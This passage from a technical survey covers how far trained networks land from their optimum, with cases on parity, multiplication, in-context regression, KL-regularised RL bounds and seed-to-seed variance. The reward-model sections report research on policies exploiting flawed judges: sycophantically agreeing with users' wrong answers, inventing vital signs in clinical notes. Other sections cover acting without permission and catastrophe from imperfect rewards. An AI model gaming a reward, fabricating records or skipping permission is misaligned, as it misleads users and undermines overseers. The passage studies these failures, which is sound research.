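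Training may not find the correct solution even when that solution scores best on the objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of description length that gradient descent can minimise. Each weight has a probability distribution, and the weights take fewer bits to describe when they cluster around a few shared values. The paper tests this method on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

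A compiler that turns programs into transformer weights provided a correct solution. Starting from those weights, the model needed about 870 bits and was right on every test string, including strings longer than those in training. Starting from random weights, training with the same objective ended at about 2.8 million bits. That model fitted all the training strings but got only 60.4% of the longer test strings right, hardly better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The compiled network shows that the trained model was millions of bits from the optimum and that the search had failed to find it. Shaw and colleagues saw the same failure in a much simpler network, where the shared values collapsed into a single cluster during training.

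### Multiplication that ordinary training does not find

A witness can also come from training the same network in a different way. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers. The network outputs the eight digits of the product, starting with the ones digit. After ordinary training, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole products. Results stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and were the same after 60. A network with 12 layers did no better.

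The researchers then trained an identical network using implicit chain of thought. At first, each example included the working between the question and the answer, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass, they deleted eight more symbols from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. The network then got all 1,000 test problems right without producing any working.

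By the end, both networks had the same architecture, the same input and the same task, so the successful network proves that the other was far from the global optimum. To see what ordinary training had missed, number the digits of the factors a and b from the lowest, starting at 0. The digit c_k of the product follows from

ĉ_k = (sum of a_i × b_j over all i + j = k) + r_(k−1)

c_k = last digit of ĉ_k

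r_k = ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down

where r is the carry, which starts at zero. For 12 × 34, the running totals ĉ are 8, 10 and 4, which give the digits 8, 0 and 4 and so the answer 408. In a four-digit problem, the lowest digit depends on a single product of two digits. The fourth digit depends on four products and on a carry that involves six more.

Under ordinary training, the losses for the two lowest digits and the highest digit quickly fell to nearly zero, and the loss for the third-lowest followed later. The losses for the four digits in between levelled off and stayed high. Bai and colleagues could recover the running totals much more accurately from the internal signals of the successful network than from those of the ordinarily trained one.

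This suggested a simple remedy. They returned to ordinary training, without any working in the examples, and added a second term to the loss:

L = L_answer + λ × (mean squared error in predicting ĉ_k)

The prediction is a linear function of the outputs of two attention heads, so the network has to make the running total available in those outputs to lower the extra term. With this term added, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, with the sixth-lowest digit last.

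Bai and colleagues describe the ordinary network as stuck in a local optimum. Their evidence proves that the network was not at the global optimum, but it is less certain that it was stuck in a local one. The middle digits continued to produce gradients while their losses stayed flat, which could also happen at a saddle point or on a long plateau. In Gopalani and Hu's sequence task, the loss fell abruptly after such a plateau. Sixty passes without improvement make a later fall less likely but do not rule it out.

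Researchers also disagree about why ordinary training fails. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where the network has to combine digits that are far apart in its input. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a row, not from multiplication itself.

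Wei writes the two numbers in binary and puts the product of each pair of bits in its own cell of a grid. At every step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where carries move to the next cell. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of two to six bits. By repeating the step, it multiplied random pairs of numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in Wei's tests.

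Wei gave the same grids to transformers and other architectures. They too learned to perform single steps perfectly in training, but their accuracy fell to zero when Wei applied the steps repeatedly to larger numbers. Perfect accuracy in training therefore did not mean that they had learned a rule that works at every size.

The grid experiment shows that multiplication does not have to involve long-range dependencies. They may still have been a problem for Bai's transformer, which received its digits in a row, and Wei accepts that they are real for that combination of input and network. Wei also gave the small network a lot of help, since its input already contained every product of two bits and its training data included the correct next state for each step. Because its architecture and input differ from those of Bai's model, its results are not evidence against that model.

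Other changes to training can help. Wei reports that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% with techniques such as reversing the order of the output digits and balancing the training examples. These results make it risky to treat a failure of ordinary training as a limit of the architecture.

### Regression, where missing the optimum helps

In multiplication, a lower training loss would have brought the network closer to what the researchers wanted. The opposite can happen with in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of in-context learning simple enough to have an exact optimum.

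Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer receives up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is w · x plus random noise, and has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained the model only on these, with new inputs and new noise every time. They also wanted to know whether the model could solve new tasks from the same distribution.

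The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE). It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights p_i add up to 1. The better a training task fits the examples in the prompt, the more weight it gets. For tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, the best predictor is instead ridge regression:

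ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs in the prompt, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula does not refer to the training tasks at all.

An example in which each task is a single number, w, shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = −1 and w = 2, the noise variance is 0.25 as in the main experiments, and the new task is w = 1. If the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1, dMMSE estimates w as 1.99 and ridge regression gives 0.8. After ten identical examples, the estimates are 2.00 and 0.98. dMMSE, the training optimum, puts almost all its weight on the nearest training task, and further examples increase that weight.

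With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched dMMSE, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their training loss rose above that of dMMSE, but they did much better than dMMSE on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more sequences per task moved the model towards dMMSE when the number of tasks was well below this threshold, but towards ridge regression when it was above, even though a lower training loss was possible in principle. A standard run at 2¹⁵ tasks included about 3,900 sequences per task, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn them.

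The threshold depends on the set-up. Doubling the number of dimensions roughly doubled it, and stronger weight decay lowered it but also worsened performance. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and training it four times as long did not change it. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold.

These results do not prove that the transformers missed their own global optimum. The dMMSE formula has the lowest loss of any predictor, so the difference between its loss and the transformer's is an upper limit on the optimality gap. To use the formula as proof that they did miss it, someone would have to produce weights with which the same transformer computes the formula for all 2¹⁵ tasks. If no such weights exist, ridge regression may be close to the best that the network can do.

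Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a blurred version of dMMSE, which imitates a model that remembers every task imprecisely. Even with the best amount of blurring, the blurred version did worse on new tasks than the transformer, so imperfect memory of that kind cannot explain the result. But larger models have higher thresholds, which suggests that capacity matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds. One arises because memorisation slows down as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution forms at about the same speed. The other probably arises because the network has limited room to represent and retrieve the tasks.

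The later paper *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracked how close two-layer transformers came to each solution during training on up to 32,768 tasks. The models trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first approached ridge regression and then turned towards dMMSE. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose, while further training improved their fit to the training tasks.

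Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, after n examples, the better of two solutions is approximately the one with the lower value of

n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures complexity and works like an effective number of parameters. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.001 higher than dMMSE but a λ that is lower by 50. Ridge regression is then preferable until n reaches about 670,000. If the difference in loss is only 0.0001, as it might be with more training tasks, the change comes at about 8 million.

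Their measurements partly support the explanation. The estimated complexity of the dMMSE-like models rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge phase appeared. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising. The theory also predicts that dMMSE should always replace ridge regression eventually, but models above the threshold never left ridge regression during the experiments. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to limited capacity, too little training or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian statistics.

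*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) reports the same two kinds of solution in regression, classification and a task of drawing balls from urns. A formula with three free parameters, based on a similar trade-off, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The time before a model switched from the general solution to memorisation grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a simple model of documents with different topics. The general solution comes first, remains stable for a period that lengthens with the number of topics, and is then replaced by the specialised one.

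Below the threshold, the checkpoint that handles new tasks best therefore comes from the middle of the run, and training to convergence makes the model worse at them. Raventós and colleagues found that the step at which their small transformer came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, up to 2¹⁰ tasks. They could find that step only because they had the formula for ridge regression to compare the transformer with.

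### When nobody knows the answer

Developers of large models usually have no correct network or formula for comparison, and tests on held-out data are a poor substitute. In the counting experiment, the network that Lan and colleagues selected was correct on every held-out string, from n = 22 to n = 71, although these were far longer than any in the training set. Its first error was at n = 73. Someone who did not know the rule would have had good reason to think that the network had learned to count. Because the researchers knew the rule, they knew to try longer strings and what the correct output would be. For a task such as giving honest advice, it is not clear which inputs would reveal a similar failure.

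Anyone can see that the multiplication answers are wrong, and the lowest possible loss is essentially zero because every product has exactly one correct answer. But fixing the problem required knowledge of the algorithm, since the worked steps and the running totals both came from the method taught in schools. Without them, the flat losses at both two and 12 layers could easily have been mistaken for a limit of the architecture.

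In regression, whether the result counts as a success depends on what the developers wanted. If they had cared only about the M training tasks, the models above the threshold would have fallen short. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. Nobody can therefore say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

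One could mix tasks with known solutions into a large model's training data and check whether the model finds those solutions. This would test the training method on those tasks, but the results might not carry over to others. Researchers choose such tasks for their short, exact solutions, which other tasks may lack. Even for a single task, the outcome can depend on how the training examples are written. The same two-layer transformer got about 1% of its products right when its early training examples left out the working, and about 100% when they included it.

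## Bounds on how far a near-optimal model can depart from the optimum

Developers who have no known solution to compare a checkpoint with cannot generally rely on a small optimality gap to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. In the one-parameter example with a slight tilt, for instance, two distant valleys were almost equally deep. But for two objectives used to train language models, cross-entropy and reward with a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, a small gap does limit how much the outputs can differ from the optimum, though only on average.

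### What a small excess loss guarantees

Suppose that after a context x, the true probability of the next token y is p(y|x) and the model's probability is q(y|x). The model's expected cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y|x). Using the true probabilities would give the lowest possible value, the entropy of the text. The difference between the two is

excess loss = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) log(p(y|x) / q(y|x))

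The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p‖q). It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on probabilities. The probabilities that p and q assign to any event, such as the next token being a verb, differ by at most √(KL/2). If the excess loss is 0.02 nats, the average difference over contexts is at most √0.01, or 0.1. Actual differences can come close to this limit. If two tokens have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.022 nats, so the limit is 0.104 and the actual difference is 0.1.

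This guarantee compares the model with the true distribution, which the network may be unable to represent. The optimality gap compares the model only with the network's best setting, and a small gap doesn't guarantee that their predictions are close. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, but the network can only produce 0.6 and 0.4 or the reverse. Both settings have the same loss, so both are globally optimal, but the probabilities they give each outcome differ by 0.2.

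The excess loss of real language models is uncertain because the entropy of text is unknown. If the constant of 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law were the true entropy, Chinchilla's excess loss would be about 0.25 nats per token, and its next-token probabilities could be off by at most 0.35 on average.

Small differences also add up over a passage. An excess of 0.02 nats per token becomes 2 nats over 100 tokens, where Pinsker's bound is 1 and excludes no possible difference. The bound √(1 − e^(−KL)) is tighter for large divergences and gives 0.93.

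### Large errors on rare inputs

A model's average loss can be close to optimal even if the model is very wrong on a rare input. Suppose a model is perfect except on one input in a million, where its divergence from the truth is 10 nats. If that input has only one correct answer, the model gives that answer a probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The average loss rises by only 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. The better optimiser in the 8-billion-parameter experiment described earlier lowered the loss by 0.04, which is 4,000 times as much.

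An excess loss of 0.02 means that at most 0.2% of inputs can have a divergence of 10 nats or more. This limit is useful if individual errors do little harm, but not if a single one could be a disaster. Continuing to train a model on the inputs it receives in use does not remove the problem. UK AISI points out that this bounds only the average regret, so single errors can still occur. Error rates at an approximate equilibrium in a game are likewise bounded only on average. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some models can behave badly on rare inputs that no efficient test of their outputs would find.

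### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training raises the reward they receive. The model's probabilities for each answer are called its policy, π. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the objective is

G(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

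where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. The second part, summed over answers, is β × KL(π‖π_ref).

This objective has an exact solution, as Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, explain. Reweight the reference policy by exp(r/β) and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

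π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels:

G(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy and the divergence cannot be negative, so π* is the unique optimum and its value is β log Z. Any other policy falls short of that value by exactly β × KL(π‖π*).

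With β = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 means a divergence of 0.2 nats, so the trained policy's probability for any set of answers differs from the optimal one by at most √0.1, or about 0.32. This guarantee is loose even though the gap looks small. With several prompts, as *PoEM* (2026) notes, the gap is β times the average divergence over prompts, so a large divergence on a rare prompt again adds little to the gap.

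For example, suppose two answers, A and B, have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 0.05. The optimal policy gives A with probability 0.88 and has a value of 0.972. A trained policy that gives A with probability 0.6 has a value of 0.959. This small gap in value, 0.013, corresponds to a difference of 0.28 in the probability of giving A.

This formula requires no search over parameters, unlike the certificates for small networks. It compares the trained policy with the best policy of any kind, so it never underestimates the gap between the trained policy and the best one the network can represent.

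The formula extends to tasks with many steps. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the gap as the expected sum of β times the divergence at each step, with later steps counting less. The sum covers only the situations that the trained policy reaches, so a gap of zero guarantees nothing about what the policy would do in situations it never reaches in training.

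### Checking the optimum one answer at a time

The formula for π* can also be rearranged into a test. At the optimum, the quantity

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value, β log Z, for every answer to a prompt. Testers can calculate it from the reward and the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. In the two-answer example, it is 0.972 for both answers under the optimal policy, but 0.991 for A and 0.911 for B under the trained one. The higher value for A means that the trained policy gives A too little probability.

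Tang and colleagues proved that, among policies that can produce the same answers as the reference policy, only π* passes this test for every answer. They also turned the test into a training method that reduces the variance of this quantity across answers. In a small problem with a known optimum, they trained only on answers sampled from the reference policy. Their method converged to the optimum, but a standard policy-gradient method did not.

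The spread of the test values also limits the gap. A bound in *PoEM* implies that if the highest and lowest values over all answers differ by Δ, the gap is at most Δ²/(8β). In the example, Δ is 0.080 and the bound is 0.016, close to the true gap of 0.013.

In practice, testers can examine only a sample of the possible answers. Two sampled answers with different values prove that a policy is not optimal, but equal values do not prove that it is optimal, because an answer outside the sample might have a much higher value.

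### Why the optimal value is hard to estimate

Another way to measure the gap would be to estimate the optimal value, β log Z, and subtract the checkpoint's own value. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference policy. Estimating it from a sample of answers can be unreliable because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare answers with high rewards.

Suppose β is 0.05 and every answer has a reward of 0 except one, which has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. This answer has a weight of e^20, or about 485 million, so Z is about 486 and the optimal value is 0.31. The optimal policy would give this answer 99.8% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If it does, the estimate of the optimal value would be 0, and the untrained reference policy would pass the test on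 every sampled answer even though its value is 0.31 below the optimum.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that estimates of this type generally need about exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) samples. For the rare answer, that is about a million. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, it is about 5 × 10²¹, which is far too many to draw. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives an even larger number for the same case, about 10⁴⁰, using a criterion based on the noise in the estimate of Z.

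The estimate of the optimal value also tends to be too low, which makes a checkpoint's gap look smaller than it is. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that taking the logarithm biases the estimate. The bias is downward because the logarithm curves downwards. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes one workaround, which replaces the logarithm of Z with an average reward. This may be good enough for training, but in the example it would again put the optimal value near 0.

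Matrenok and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of reference answers that score no higher. If ties are rare, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). With β = 0.05, the optimal value is 0.85 for every prompt.

They use this formula for training, but one could also use it to measure the gap by sampling answers from the checkpoint, averaging their quantile rewards minus the penalty, and subtracting the result from 0.85. The drawback is a different objective, which reflects whether one answer is better than another but not by how much.

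### Nearly equal rewards, opposite actions

Without the penalty, a small gap no longer limits how far a policy's behaviour can differ from the optimal policy's. Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 0.999. The optimal policy always chooses A, but a policy that always chooses B has a gap of only 0.001. If A means asking for permission and B means going ahead without it, the developers may care a great deal about the difference, even though it barely affects the reward.

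With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, the optimum chooses A with probability 0.505. Always choosing B scores 0.035 below the optimum, so the objective clearly separates the two policies. But the optimum now chooses between A and B almost at random. The penalty makes near-optimal policies similar by keeping them all close to the reference, which helps only if the reference already behaves acceptably.

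A weak penalty does little to keep a near-optimal policy close to the optimum. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a policy can come within ε of the highest reward only if the penalty's strength, β, is of order ε or less. With β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10 nats, which is enough for almost any difference in behaviour. The same paper shows that under such a weak penalty, training can make the best answers exponentially less likely before the penalty begins to correct the policy.

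A small gap does not always determine which goal a model has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that always goes to the corner earns full reward except in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. If those mazes make up 1% of training and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's gap is at most 0.01. But if the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and the policy earns at least 0.5 less than an optimal policy in each of them, its average gap is at least 0.45.

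They prove that this can happen whenever the share of revealing mazes in training is no larger than the gap training leaves between the policy's performance and the optimum. The theorem shows only that such a near-optimal policy exists, not that training will find it.

They replace the average with the worst case. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the policy's reward, and an adversary chooses the mazes where the policy's regret is highest. A policy that can see the layout could in principle have zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training comes within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including those it meets after training.

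This guarantee is much stronger than a small average gap, but it requires access to the revealing mazes during training and a correct reward in them. In experiments, existing regret-based methods produced policies that pursued the wrong goal less often than those from standard training, but the methods did not always find a policy with low worst-case regret.

### When the reward itself is wrong

So far, "optimum" has meant the optimum of the training objective. The reward in that objective often comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as a judge, and either can be wrong. Regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward, can then be large even if the policy is optimal for the training objective.

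If the reward is wrong by at most ε on every answer, replacing it with the true reward changes the value of any policy by at most ε. The policy that is best for the wrong reward therefore loses at most 2ε on the true objective, and its divergence from the true optimum is at most 2ε/β. *PoEM* also derives a tighter limit on the divergence for small errors, ε²/(2β²). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the tighter limit is 0.02 nats, which allows probabilities to differ by up to 0.1.

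But developers usually know only a reward model's average error on a sample. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the danger with an example in which the reference policy has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

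The reward correctly ranks the two common answers, but it overrates the rare third one. The formula for π* gives the effect of optimising this reward under penalties of different strengths:

| Policy | Share of answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.74 |
| Optimum for β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| Optimum for β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| Optimum for β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
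| Optimum for β = 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.40 |

All four trained policies are exact global optima of their objectives. A moderate penalty leads to better answers than the reference gives, while a weak one leads to the worst answer nearly every time.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a general bound for such cases. If h is the true reward and r the learned one, then

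regret ≤ (1/2β) × C × Var(h − r)

The variance measures the learned reward's error on the distribution from which the labelled examples came. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability after optimisation and its probability in that distribution. This maximum also includes the optimal policies for the true reward and for every blend of the true and learned rewards. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise finds that the reward model's error grows with the distance between the policy and the reward model's training data.

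A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be extremely low. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.05 and the labelled answers come from the reference policy, C can be as high as 485 million.

Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a simple case in which a judge looks accurate but is dangerous to optimise. The judge correctly gives good answers their true reward of 0, but it gives a positive score to bad answers, whose true reward is −1. If that score is 0.5 and the reference policy gives one bad answer in a thousand, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.002. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy for this judge gives a bad answer 96% of the time. The policy's regret is about 1.3, well within the bound of about 21.

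They found the same effect with a real language model, which answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. They allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, and calculated the optimal policy exactly, so incomplete training could not contribute to its errors. The original model was wrong on 3.1% of questions. The optimal policy for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, with β = 0.25, was wrong on 37.7%.

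Correcting the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model barely helped, and the error rate stayed above 33%. Nearly all of those answers were correct, so few of them revealed the judge's mistakes. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sampled from the envelope, a distribution that gives more weight to any answer that some plausible reward could make likely. Correcting the judge on 256 of those answers reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

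In another experiment, they trained a model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded complete records. After they revised the judge's instructions using eight ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they used eight notes from the envelope instead, the share fell to 1.0%. They used a stronger language model, not a physician, to identify invented findings. The method also assumes the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's, which developers typically cannot verify.

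More labels do not help if people's judgements measure something other than the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward model trained on comparisons in which people consider where each step leads. In an example with three states, the best-fitting reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant, so the model rewards a useful step as if it were a goal. The optimal policy for this reward earns an average true reward of −1 per step, although another policy has a positive average.

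A flawed reward can also cause harm without further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model rates highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which this method can select the worst of the sampled answers, even though the reward model's average error is small.

Some results suggest that strong optimisation of an imperfect reward is dangerous in general. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which omitting a single attribute of human values from the reward leads to catastrophe under certain conditions. It also cites an objection that the model considers only a limited range of imperfect rewards.

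*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe by maximising an imperfect reward, unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But it also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with limited capabilities can use an imperfect reward to do better than the status quo. So when the reward is flawed, proof that training reached the global optimum could be a reason for concern, and a checkpoint that missed it may be better to use.

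## Repeated runs and deployed systems: similar scores, different behaviour

A nearly optimal model can behave quite differently from the optimum, especially on rare inputs, but the bounds do not show how much real models differ. One way to find out is to train again with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. These usually include the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. The architecture, data and objective stay the same, so if two runs reach nearly the same score but behave differently, the score did not determine the behaviour.

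### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tried this with BERT, an early transformer language model, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time continuing training from the same released parameters. The new task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT differed between runs.

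All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on test examples from the same source as the training data. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This works for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but not for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the models. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. Results on the other five main categories of HANS were reasonably consistent.

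The small differences on the standard test were probably little help in choosing among the models. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan fine-tuned the same size of BERT 1,000 times on a smaller task. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The rest was due to the particular examples in the test set. The top 15% of runs on one set of held-out examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another. For a larger BERT, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited examples was 2.08 points, so the best score does sometimes identify a better model.

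McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima. Test accuracies cannot confirm this, and each run made only three passes through the data, so it may have stopped before reaching any minimum. The weights do provide some evidence. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the models that used the shortcut and those that did not in separate basins of the loss.

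D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. Many predictors can score equally well on the usual held-out test, and the data, the objective and that test do not determine which one training will produce. Their study is one of several that found differences between runs on stress tests, which, like HANS, target particular weaknesses.

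### Abilities that only some runs acquire

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the results of repeated runs can fall into two separate clusters, one of successes and one of failures, so the average of a few runs may not describe them well.

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each network size and trained every network until it converged on the training lengths. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, even with perfect accuracy on the training lengths. At many larger sizes, some runs did well on the longer numbers and others did poorly. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with network size. A developer who trained one network of each size could therefore see either a smooth improvement or a sudden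 jump, depending on the seeds.

Another experiment tested which grammar rule a network learns. The task was to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules give the same result for all the questions in the training data, but the wrong rule turns "My unicorn that can sing does move" into "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

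Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 80 seeds for each setting. The training data also included sentences that encouraged either the correct rule or the wrong one. When 90% of these encouraged the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the revealing sentences, but some scored 0%. Even when all of these sentences encouraged the correct rule, some runs still learned the wrong one. Three-layer networks varied less, scoring around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Greater capacity therefore made networks follow a rule more consistently, but not always the intended rule.

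Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 different random starts for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0% because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher.

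The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on exam questions instead of counting correct answers, so they do not come from all-or-nothing scoring. The training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, with no obvious sign of two kinds of model, though the clusters could still differ slightly in training loss. The experiment is weaker evidence about full training, because most of each model's weights started out the same. The clusters also differed mainly in whether the models could follow the answer format, rather than in their knowledge.

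Repeated full runs exist for smaller language models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. With the five original models, this gave 50 runs. Training progressed similarly in most of them, with some outliers.

Even when training is consistent overall, an ability can appear earlier in one run than in another. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten initialisations at the same five sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task requires. Two runs that stop at the same step can therefore differ because only one has acquired an ability so far, and further training might remove that difference.

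Averages over many tests can hide this variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared language models with and without an initial phase of training on artificial strings, using three seeds for each. Without that phase, all three seeds had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, and the phase raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But on a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher who used only one seed could have concluded either that the artificial strings help grammar or that they harm it.

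*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. At first the models barely differed, because all of them gave nearly uniform probabilities. Their predictions then rapidly became more alike, rapidly moved apart and, except in smaller models, slowly came together again. This last phase was faster in larger models. The models also agreed more on common words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words.

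This is fairly encouraging for large models, since their predictions depend less on the seed. But the average is over ordinary text, which consists mostly of common words, and models trained from different seeds still disagree most on rare ones.

### What agreement between runs can prove

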